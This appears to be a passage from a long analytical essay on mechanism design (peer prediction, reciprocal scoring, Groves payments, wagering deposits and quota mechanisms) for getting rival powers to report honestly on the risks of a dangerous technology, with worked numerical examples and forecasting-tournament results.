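Three powers are too few for the fine to work in the example. When all three report honestly, the other two reports agree 68 percent of the time, so each power often pays the fine. With the Brier payments above, the fine must exceed 0.44β for a power to earn more by reporting honestly than by always saying "safe". But at that level, the powers earn more in another equilibrium, in which each ignores its test and says "dangerous" at random 30 percent of the time. Random answers agree less often than honest ones, so the powers pay fewer fines.

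### Surprisingly common answers

Peer prediction also requires whoever designs the payments to know the common prior. The Bayesian truth serum, introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), gets this information from the participants. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards accurate predictions, and it also rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

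Suppose thousands of laboratories run the same test. Those that see an alarm predict that 38 percent of the laboratories will say "dangerous", and the rest predict 22 percent.

| | Share who say "dangerous" | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is dangerous | 80% | 35% |
| Technology is safe | 20% | 25% |

A laboratory that has seen an alarm thinks the first row is 31 percent likely. If an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, the laboratory expects to score 0.10 for saying "dangerous" and −0.32 for saying "safe". It still thinks most laboratories will say "safe", but its own alarm makes it expect more alarms than the others do. The method can therefore reward a minority for answering honestly.

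Prelec's original method needs a very large group. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe a later version that works with three participants and two possible answers. It takes participant A's prediction of how likely others are to answer "dangerous", raises it if B says "dangerous" or lowers it if B says "safe", and scores the result against C's answer. This version still has equilibria in which the participants' answers reveal nothing.

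### Comparing answers across many questions

Multi-task mechanisms ask each participant many similar questions. They reward two participants for agreeing on the same question, then subtract the rate at which their answers to different questions agree. In a 2016 version that Gao and colleagues describe, B's score for a question is

1[B and A agree] − Σ F_B(s)F_A(s).

The first term is 1 if A and B agree and 0 if they don't. F_A(s) is how often A gives answer s on a set of other questions, and F_B(s) is how often B gives it on a separate set. The sum runs over all possible answers.

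If the powers applied this formula to many technologies like the one in the example, their average scores would be:

| What both powers do | Agreement, same technology | Agreement, different technologies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report their tests honestly | 68% | 61.5% | 0.065 |
| Always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Follow a label both can see | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Always saying "safe" now earns nothing. But a single decision about a release provides only one question, so the powers have no other questions from which to calculate what to subtract. They could compare the technology with others, but *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the field's standard assumption that all the questions are independent draws from the same distribution. An unprecedented technology is unlikely to satisfy that assumption.

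Running a hundred separate tests on the one technology would not help if each test's errors are independent. Honest answers from A and B would agree 68 percent of the time whether they came from the same test or from different tests, so the scoring would not reward honesty. To reward it, the powers would need questions whose answers vary for reasons both sides can observe, such as whether particular safeguards work. They would then have to infer the overall danger from the answers.

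Most multi-task mechanisms make honesty best only for participants who value every additional point equally, which may not be true of a government that mainly wants to beat its rival. For questions with two possible answers, Zhang and colleagues propose a mechanism that fixes in advance how many times each answer will count. If a participant gives one answer too often, the mechanism switches enough of those answers, chosen at random, to the other answer. If the other participants are honest and the signals meet mild conditions, honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score. But this method also depends on having many questions.

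### Coordinating on something easier to see

The last row of the table shows a problem that asking more questions cannot solve. Gao and colleagues consider students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see its length or formatting at a glance. Students who all grade by length will agree with one another. Their grades also vary from essay to essay, unlike a constant answer, so a multi-task mechanism treats the agreement as informative.

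If half the technologies came from A's laboratories, the powers could skip the tests and all say "dangerous" for A's technologies and "safe" for the rest. They would earn 0.5 per question, nearly eight times the reward for honesty.

Gao and colleagues prove that every mechanism that does not require knowledge of how the participants' information is distributed has this weakness in some setting. When the useful signal takes effort to obtain and an easier one is available, all participants are sometimes better off coordinating on the easier signal than reporting honestly. The mechanism cannot determine from the reports alone which signal they came from.

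Their remedy is to check some reports against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. Participants can receive a reward based on the trusted report when there is a check, and a flat payment otherwise. If checks are frequent enough, honesty becomes a dominant strategy, so participants no longer need to trust one another. Adding peer prediction to the unchecked reports doesn't reduce the number of checks needed in any of the mechanisms they examine, and can increase it. Powers that could find such an evaluator would do better without peer prediction, but the evaluator would need access to their tests or the ability to repeat them.

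### What participants do in experiments

Experiments confirm that people can find the dishonest equilibria. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 methods, Lehmann (2025) describes a 2014 study in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer prediction game. They could see what they might earn and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than the truth. Workers who received a flat fee were more honest.

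Coordination was easy in that game because people played many rounds and could see the possible earnings. Peer prediction also had no chance to motivate effort, since participants only had to repeat a signal they had already seen. Kong and colleagues add that the experimenters never told participants about the honest equilibrium, though a real survey organizer would have reason to tell them.

Most tests of the truth serum show only whether people believe that honesty will earn them the most, because researchers usually tell participants so without explaining the scoring. In one study that Lehmann reviews, 81 percent of students said they would vote for a donation in a hypothetical vote, while 40 percent voted for one in a real vote. Telling students that the scoring rewarded honesty reduced the hypothetical figure to 66 percent. Governments would calculate the payments themselves and notice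 the equilibria in which honesty isn't best.

Some results are more encouraging. In another experiment in Lehmann's review, participants saw their truth-serum scores after each question but were not told that honesty paid, and over time they claimed to recognize fewer made-up names. In peer betting, a recent method, people bet on one another's answers. Participants did more unpaid work to gather evidence under this method than for a flat fee, though less than when they bet on the true answer. Lehmann still calls the evidence for these methods as a group "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend using them in policy.

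### Different starting beliefs and secret evidence

Rival powers may not share a prior. If the payments assume a 10 percent starting risk but A, B and C start from 2, 4 and 3 percent, all three would expect to earn more by saying "safe", even after an alarm. After an alarm, B would put the chance that another honest power says "dangerous" at about 29 percent, just below the 30 percent at which B would expect to earn more by saying "dangerous". Payments based on a 3 percent prior would make all three honest again, but the designer would need to know roughly what the powers believe.

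Miller and colleagues suggest asking participants for their prior beliefs before they see the evidence. This may work for reviewers who care only about their scores. But if the powers use these priors to calculate the collective risk, B can overstate its prior to bring about a ban.

Peer prediction also has trouble with secret evidence. Waggoner and Chen prove that no mechanism can make honesty strictly best in every case without using some knowledge of what participants know. In their proof, one participant can distinguish situations that look identical to everyone else. If A's laboratories have found a flaw that B and C cannot detect, the discovery does not help A predict their reports. A's best report is the same whether or not it has found the flaw, so peer prediction gives it no reason to disclose the evidence the others most need.

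### When the powers care about the decision

Wüthrich and colleagues wrote that they knew of no peer prediction model in which participants have a stake in the decision. Miller and colleagues had already considered a simpler conflict of interest, in which a reviewer gains a fixed amount from giving a particular report. They show that the designer can choose a limit and make payments large enough to outweigh any such gain up to that limit. According to Lehmann, a 2025 paper on peer betting by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee also includes incentives to lie, which it treats as a cost of honesty. It finds that larger rewards make participants more truthful, but that incentives to lie reduce their effort to gather evidence. Lehmann's own framework excludes participants who care how the decision maker uses their answers, on the grounds that they need different mechanisms.

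In the three-power example, payments large enough to deter one power from lying also give all three a stronger reason to suppress alarms. Suppose B's report alone decides whether to impose a ban worth γ to B, and the others report honestly. Then β must be at least about 35γ to deter B from inventing an alarm. At that level, each power would gain about 4.9γ if all three coordinated on reporting "safe" instead of reporting honestly. This is several times what the ban is worth to B, so even B would prefer to join in.

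A single power that ignores the payments can also remove the others' incentive to report honestly. Suppose the powers score each report against one of the other two, chosen at random, and C expects B to say "dangerous" no matter what. Even if A is honest and C's own test was reassuring, C sees a 61 percent chance that the report it is scored against will say "dangerous". C should therefore say "dangerous" too. B then loses no money by raising a false alarm, because "dangerous" is now the best prediction of what the others will say. If A instead always says "safe" and B is honest, C should say "safe" even when its own test raises an alarm.

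Allies can coordinate more easily than rivals. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the partner for each comparison at random after the reports are in, and looking for suspicious patterns. With only three powers, though, random choice still matches each of two allies with its fellow ally half the time. If A and C always say "safe" and B stays honest, each ally expects about 0.88β, compared with 0.81β if all three are honest.

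The powers could fund one another's payments so that the total is always zero, which would prevent them from all profiting by coordinating. Miller and colleagues leave open whether a smaller group could still profit at the others' expense. In the example, under one such arrangement with fixed partners, two allies who always say "safe" take an average of 0.026β from the honest third power.

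## Estimating risks that cannot be checked for decades

A release may cause no visible harm for decades and still end in catastrophe. If the powers must wait until 2100 to score their forecasts, the officials who made them will be dead, and if the worst happens, nobody will be alive to receive a reward for accuracy. Researchers have proposed two substitutes for forecasts of the eventual outcome: forecasts of early warning signs and forecasts of what other forecasters will say.

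### Scoring forecasts of warning signs

People who assess the risk of rare events get little feedback on their estimates. *Incentive Compatibility in Risk Assessment Mechanisms* (Page, 1981) therefore proposes that several assessors compete to forecast an indicator event, a related event whose outcome is known much sooner. For a dangerous technology, the indicator might be a containment failure at a test site within two years. A formula fixed in advance sets the payments based on all the assessors' probabilities and whether the indicator event happens.

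Page compares this with a Groves mechanism, a standard way to get participants to report honestly what a shared project is worth to them. Suppose a project is worth 6 to A, −2 to B and −1 to C. The group goes ahead if the reported values add up to more than zero, and then pays each participant the sum of the others' reported values. This sum is negative for A, who pays 3, while B receives 5 and C receives 4. Each ends up with 3, the project's total value. Each participant therefore wants the project exactly when the true total is positive, and none can gain by lying. However, B and C receive 6 more than A pays, and someone outside the group has to supply the difference.

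Page constructs a mechanism of this form for probabilities. Honesty is a dominant strategy for risk-neutral assessors, but the mechanism can't balance its budget either. Page also describes a class of mechanisms, different from Groves's, in which honesty is dominant and the budget balances. Hudson's zero-sum payments achieve both by subtracting the other assessors' average score, which balances the budget without changing which report is best for an assessor.

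*A Groves-Like Mechanism in Risk Assessment*, a companion paper by Page, examines whether such payments pool information, reward research and reveal which assessor knows most. In the cases it covers, the Groves-like mechanism does well on these goals compared with four traditional mechanisms.

Rival powers can defeat the method by being honest about the indicator and lying about what it implies. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a containment failure. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if there is a failure and 1.25 percent if there isn't. Its overall estimate is

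0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 1.25% = 4%.

The powers score forecasts of a containment failure, but they never score claims about how dangerous a failure would be. B can therefore honestly report a 20 percent chance of failure, earn the best score it can expect, and raise its overall figure to 11 percent by claiming that a failure would mean a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. A can also forecast the failure honestly and insist that such failures are harmless.

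They could instead agree on the link before anyone makes a forecast. If they adopted B's honest figures, B would have to report a 27.3 percent chance of a containment failure to raise the implied risk from 4 percent to 5. That would add 0.0053β to its expected Brier penalty, about 50 times the added penalty for the same one-point lie in a directly scored forecast of the catastrophe. But B would then have an incentive to argue for a stronger link during the negotiations, where exaggeration isn't penalized. And if A runs the test site, it may be able to conceal a failure.

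*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends using clusters of indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another. A mistake about one indicator's link to the outcome then matters less, though a power with a stake can still misstate all the links. The paper also suggests scoring forecasters against one another on the long-run outcome itself.

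### Predicting another group's median

In reciprocal scoring, organizers divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups, and each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group. This form of peer prediction rewards agreement directly, so it works only if forecasters expect the other group to look for the right answer.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can guess zero without effort, find 100 million in a quick search, or arrive at 500 million through careful modeling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium, and the organizer doesn't know which answer is best.

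Now suppose that one of them, Anna, always does the careful work. Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does this, though they need not know who. If they also expect everyone who does the work to reach the same answer, only the careful answer can win, so they do the work too.

This argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize, which lets one careful person spoil any other agreement. In practice, Karger and colleagues pay forecasters by how close they come to the other group's median, and one person has little effect on the median of a dozen. If the other eleven members of each group guess zero, both medians are zero, and guessing zero still earns the most. Careful forecasters must make up more than half of each group to rule this out, and the others must know that they do.

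### Two experiments

The first experiment tested the method on questions whose answers could soon be checked. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. The second competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The third entered a lottery for the prizes regardless of accuracy.

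| Group | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, full range | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against reality | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The errors are on a standardized scale, and lower is better. The two scored groups did equally well on the central forecasts, and both beat the unscored group. When the researchers also counted the forecasts of high and low values, the group scored against reality did slightly better than the one scored against superforecasters.

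This is good evidence that people will work to match a panel they respect. But the superforecasters on that panel were competing to predict the real outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two groups are scored only against each other. The instructions also told participants that accuracy was the best way to win.

In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters were scored only against each other. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how eleven policies and two combinations of policies would change the number. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that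 year.

Forecasters who agreed could still be wrong. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, they expected about 110,000 deaths and gave a 5 percent chance of more than 300,000, but the count was near 317,000 by the end of September. Nobody can check the policy estimates directly. Later research supported the forecasters' low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post on the method, points out that forecasters could match published research by finding the best paper and repeating its results.

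Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey also admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, by an average of about 15 percent. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if they thought it was inaccurate. They misreported their beliefs even though none of them represented a government with a stake in the result.

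### When the forecasters represent rival powers

Karger and colleagues list four ways to game reciprocal scoring and suggest remedies for each. Most of the remedies depend on conditions that delegates of rival powers would not meet.

| Way to game the method | Suggested remedy | With delegates of rival powers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a bias you expect in the other group | Recruit people with strong records | Everyone expects delegates to follow instructions |
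| Ignore evidence the other group lacks | Use large teams, so that someone finds it | Secret evidence stays secret |
| Guess instead of doing the work | Judge explanations and make contributions visible | Governments already have analysts, but may not share their work |
| Agree on answers with a friend in the other group | Hide identities, monitor discussions, add groups | Allied governments can agree on answers in advance |

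The remedy for private evidence depends heavily on open information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 percent, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. But if A's laboratories have found a hidden flaw and each person on the other team has an independent 0.1 percent chance of discovering it, the chance that all 50 miss it is 95 percent, so A's delegates would earn more by forecasting as if the flaw didn't exist.

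A larger prize doesn't solve the problem of bias either. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize, and who loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)².

Here f is the forecast, θ is the true value and f̄ is the average of the other forecasts. The weights α and π measure how much the forecaster cares about the truth and the prize. If everyone is unbiased, a forecaster's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about the others' average, so they report that guess. A larger prize then gives them more reason to do research.

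The result changes if forecasters have a stake in the decision. Suppose A and B both believe the risk is 3 percent. With no prize, each balances its stake against its concern for accuracy, so A would report 1 percent and B 11 percent. When the two powers are scored against each other, the figure each would have reported without a prize replaces θ in its formula.

| Weight on the prize | A reports | B reports | Average |
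|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% | 6% |
| π = 2α | 5% | 7% | 6% |
| π = 12α | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6% |

The prize moves the two reports toward each other by equal amounts, so their average stays at 6 percent, twice what both powers believe. C might take the rivals' agreement as confirmation of that figure. A payment based on the real outcome would instead pull both reports toward 3 percent.

The organizers could put delegates from all three powers in both groups, but if A's delegates reported low figures and B's reported high ones, C's delegates would again supply the median. Everyone would then be paid for guessing what C's delegates think instead of revealing what A's and B's know. Independent forecasters would have less reason to lie than delegates, but they wouldn't have seen the secret evidence.

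### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People can disagree widely about long-run risks even when they have no government to please. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then joined mixed groups. The organizers rewarded accuracy, persuasive arguments and, on some questions, predicting other participants' forecasts.

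| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 1% | 6% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |

These forecasts cover every cause of catastrophe, but the three powers are judging the risk from a single release. Still, a gap like the one in the first row would put two honest groups on opposite sides of a 5 percent threshold.

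Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Reciprocal scoring could quickly correct such mistakes about other people's forecasts, but it could not settle which forecasts were right.

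The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

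The study also looked for events that might settle the argument by 2030. Even the best was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. One promising question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said such a finding would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1 percent, but they saw only about a 1 percent chance of that finding. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group put the chance of a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent.

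### Whether short-run accuracy identifies the better estimate

The two groups' forecasting records give C little basis for choosing between the 1 percent and the 6 percent. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

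The two groups differed more on particular subjects. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. But the experts were further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

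Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on any of the long-run risks, so C can't use the scores to decide which extinction estimate to trust. Reciprocal scoring has the same problem, because its forecasters treat one another's short-run records as evidence of good judgment about the distant future. It can also reward forecasters for repeating a shared mistake. Someone who thought an AI gold medal was 50 percent likely, but was paid to match the superforecasters, would have done best to report their estimate of 2.3 percent. The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

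More recent forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Todd, whose own forecast was higher than most, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

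The leaders of AI companies predicted the pace of progress most accurately, although they were slightly too optimistic and had an obvious interest in promoting their products. If C had dismissed their forecasts because of that interest, its own forecasts would have been worse. But Todd scored forecasts of AI's capabilities, and a company leader who predicts those correctly may still understate how dangerous AI will be.

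## Who pays for accuracy among sovereign states

Any scheme that rewards accuracy needs someone to fund it, someone to hold the money and a way to collect from those who lose. A city can use taxes to pay the climate scientists it consults. But three rival powers have no common treasury, and any of them can refuse to pay a penalty it owes.

### Paying for honest reports of benefits

A Groves mechanism pays each power the sum of the others' reported values when a project goes ahead. For the project worth 6 to A, −2 to B and −1 to C, A pays 3, B receives 5 and C receives 4, so an outsider must supply the remaining 6. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) gave this role to the head of a company, who pays the managers of its divisions.

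The powers can eliminate the deficit by also charging each power an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Honesty remains each power's best strategy because its own report doesn't affect this charge. In a common version, the charge equals the others' total value whenever that total is positive.

| | Value of the project | Payment received, no charge | Payment received, after the charge |
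|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| B | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | −3 |

A now pays 3, which is the harm the project does to B and C. But B and C can't receive the money, because B could then gain by exaggerating its harm. If they split the payment equally, B gets 1.5 by reporting its true harm of 2. If B claims 4 instead, the project still goes ahead, A pays 5, and B gets 2.5. To keep B honest, the powers would have to give A's payment to an outsider or destroy it.

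A more carefully designed charge can't balance the budget in general. Suppose two powers, A and B, each value a project at either 2 or −1. Before any charges, their payments total 4 if both report 2, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. To balance the budget, the charges must add up to the same total in each case. A's charge depends only on B's report, and B's only on A's, so there are four possible charges. The two cases where the reports match use each charge once between them, so the four charges must add up to 4. The two cases where the reports differ also use each charge once, so the same four charges would have to add up to 2, which is a contradiction.

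The powers also cannot avoid this problem by choosing another kind of mechanism. In *Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, Green and Laffont (1979) recall their earlier proof that any mechanism of this type that always reaches the right decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy must be a Groves mechanism. They add that no choice of charges protects a Groves mechanism against coalitions. In the example, B and C can each claim a harm of 10. The powers then reject the project, and neither B nor C pays anything because the other's claim alone would have blocked it.

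Groves also assumes that what one manager observes reveals nothing about the other divisions. This does not hold for powers facing a shared danger. If B has found a flaw in A's technology that A doesn't know about, A may honestly report a benefit of 6 from a release that would harm it.

### Side bets on what rivals know

Economists have designed payments that do balance if honesty only has to be best on average, but those payments depend on what each power believes about the others. Cremer and McLean (1988) showed in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* that a seller can use bidders' beliefs about one another to earn as much, on average, as if it knew what each was willing to pay.

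*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) explains how a seller can capture everything bidders expect to gain from an auction. The seller first holds an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder must also accept a lottery whose result depends only on the other bids. If valuations are correlated, how much a bidder values the item affects what they expect others to bid. If those expectations vary enough with the bidder's valuation, the seller can set the lottery so that it costs each bidder, on average, exactly what they expected to gain from the auction.

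The three powers could attach a similar bet to the secret tests from the voting example. If B reports an alarm, it loses a stake L if A reports "safe" and wins 1.6L if A reports "dangerous". C rather than A takes the other side of the bet, because A could win it by misreporting. If A is honest, B breaks even on average when it has seen an alarm and loses 0.44L on average when it has invented one. A stake of 2.3γ is therefore enough to stop B from inventing an alarm to get a ban worth γ.

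The stake grows quickly as the tests get worse, because B's own result then reveals less about A's.

| Alarm rate, dangerous and safe technologies | Stake needed to deter a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 2.3γ |
| 60% and 40% | 29γ |
| 51% and 49% | 3,400γ |

These bets also depend on the assumption that everyone starts from a 10 percent risk. If B starts from 4 percent and the tests are the 60 and 40 percent kind, B expects to lose about 1.1γ by reporting a genuine alarm. That is more than the ban is worth to B, so B does not report the alarm.

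Fu and colleagues show that a seller who doesn't know the exact distribution of valuations may need only a short list of candidates and a few samples from the real distribution. But a first-of-its-kind release offers no samples. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, find that the seller can still extract the full surplus when slightly unsure of the bidders' beliefs, but not when the uncertainty is large. They also list risk aversion, limited liability, tight budgets and collusion among the reasons the method can fail, and all four could arise among rival powers.

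Bets can also fail to reveal a state's stake in the decision. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, trace the limits of the result to cases where people's beliefs about others don't reveal their own preferences. B might expect the same test result from A whether it would gain a little or a great deal from a ban, so the others can't learn which is true from a bet on A's report.

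### Deposits that the forecasters divide

For probability forecasts, unlike reported benefits, honesty and a balanced budget can go together, as Page and Hudson showed. The powers can go further and collect the money in advance. Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed a method that needs no outside subsidy. Each forecaster puts a deposit into a pool and, once the outcome is known, they divide the pool according to their relative accuracy. A forecaster with deposit m and score s, on a scale from 0 to 1, gains

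m(s − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score, weighted by deposits. Gains and losses cancel out, and nobody can lose more than their deposit. A power's own score also enters the average, which shrinks its reward for accuracy but doesn't change which report is best.

Suppose the three powers deposit $100 billion each, use the Brier score and honestly forecast a 2, 4 and 3 percent chance of an accident.

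| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | +$57 million | −$63 million | +$7 million |
| Accident | −$1,943 million | +$1,937 million | +$7 million |

Very little of the $300 billion moves between the powers. B would expect to lose only $540 million by reporting 13 percent instead of 4. With three equal deposits, each dollar deposited provides 67 cents of accuracy payment, so every power would have to deposit 600γ to reach the β of 400γ that C needed to stop A from understating a risk. C profits whatever happens, because squared errors favor a report in the middle of the group. A power with no evidence could also profit whatever happens by guessing the average of the others' reports.

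The method does suit alliances. According to *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016), a forecaster can't gain by splitting its wager among several identities, so an alliance gets no advantage from entering its members separately.

It's harder to see why the powers would take part. If they agreed on the risk, none would expect to win anything. If they disagree, an offer to bet is evidence about the risk. B may take A's eagerness to bet $100 billion on a low risk as a sign that A's tests went well, and decide not to bet against it. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, by Vaughan, Chen and colleagues, presents a related method for people whose beliefs don't change in response to what others do. The powers could instead require a deposit for a vote, or offer a subsidy. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) combines wagers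 with a mechanism for choosing a project, and considers using that mechanism's revenue to subsidize the forecasts.

### Where rivals could keep the deposits

Rival states can place little trust in each other's promises to pay later. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) suggests making forecasters hand over their whole declared budget before the event, so that they can't promise money they don't have.

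A bank in a third country could hold the money. The 1981 Algiers Accords, which ended the Tehran hostage crisis, set up an account at a Dutch bank to pay US claimants who won their cases against Iran. Iran agreed to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million but later let it stay below that level, so the money already in the account was more reliable than Iran's promise to add to it. Depositors must also trust the host country. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, and a power that fears the same treatment will deposit only what it can afford to lose.

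Rivals could avoid the third party by holding each other's assets. If A keeps $50 billion of B's gold and B keeps $50 billion of A's, each can seize what it holds if the other refuses to pay. But each also gains by declaring the other's forecast wrong. If both seize the gold, each ends up with as much as it started with, so neither has paid a penalty. Collateral works better if it is worth far more to its owner than to the holder, as with specialized equipment that only the owner can use.

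The two powers could also back their wagers with assets that either side can destroy. An account that needs both signatures comes close, because either side can make the money useless to both by refusing to sign. Neither can get rich by cheating the other. But a power that has lost its wager can refuse to sign until the winner gives part of the money back, and the winner may accept that rather than get nothing.

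### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Payments can fail if the powers care about their relative position. Suppose A and B each count a dollar gained by the other as 50 cents lost. An outside fund that paid A $10 billion and B $30 billion for good forecasts would leave A $5 billion worse off by its own reckoning, so A would try to block the scheme. If each counted the other's gains as a full loss, no division of the money could leave both better off.

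This attitude also undermines Groves payments. In the earlier example, B can raise A's payment to the outsider from 3 to 5 by claiming a harm of 4 instead of 2. B neither pays nor receives anything in either case, but it counts A's extra loss as a gain of 1, so honesty is no longer its best strategy.

Wagering holds up better because B's forecast affects what each power wins only through B's own score, and a better score both raises B's winnings and lowers A's. With three equal deposits, B's incentive to be honest is therefore 25 percent stronger if it counts A's losses this way. But getting B to join is harder, because losing a billion dollars to A is as bad for B as losing a billion and a half to a neutral party, and A may spend the money on the technology B fears.

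### Rationing alarms over ten decisions

Limiting how many alarms a power may raise can also discourage false ones without using money. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) describes a mechanism in which participants report on many similar decisions together, and each kind of report must appear as often as it would on average if everyone were honest.

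Suppose the powers must judge ten technologies, each with a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Only B knows which ones are. The others will ban whatever B labels "high risk", but B must use that label exactly twice. A ban is worth 1 to B if the technology is safe and 3 if it is dangerous, because B would suffer from a disaster too. Without a limit, B would label all ten "high risk". If two are dangerous, B gets 6 by labeling those two and 4 by labeling one of them and a safe technology.

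The actual number of dangerous technologies will often differ from two. If there is only one, B has to raise a false alarm, and if there are four, two go ahead without a warning. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) prove in *Quota Mechanisms* that with one participant and two possible reports, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most 1/(2√K), where K is the number of linked decisions.

| Linked decisions | Wrong decisions expected in the example | Upper limit |
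|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 5% |

If there is only one decision, the ration amounts to a 20 percent chance of a ban, regardless of what B knows. The powers would do better to ignore B and allow every release, which would be wrong only 20 percent of the time. The calculation also treats a missed disaster as no worse than a needless ban.

Linking ten decisions helps only if B gains most from banning the most dangerous technologies. Suppose one of the safe technologies would give A a decisive lead, and banning it is worth 5 to B. B will then use a claim to ban it and leave a dangerous technology unbanned. The same problem arises if nine decisions are routine and the tenth is irreversible and matters more than all the rest. B will always keep a claim for the tenth, whatever it believes about the risk.

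The powers also need to know roughly how many technologies are dangerous. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a decision maker who faces several decisions, knows nothing about how their circumstances are distributed, and wants the best guaranteed result. Under some symmetry conditions, that decision maker gains nothing by linking the decisions.

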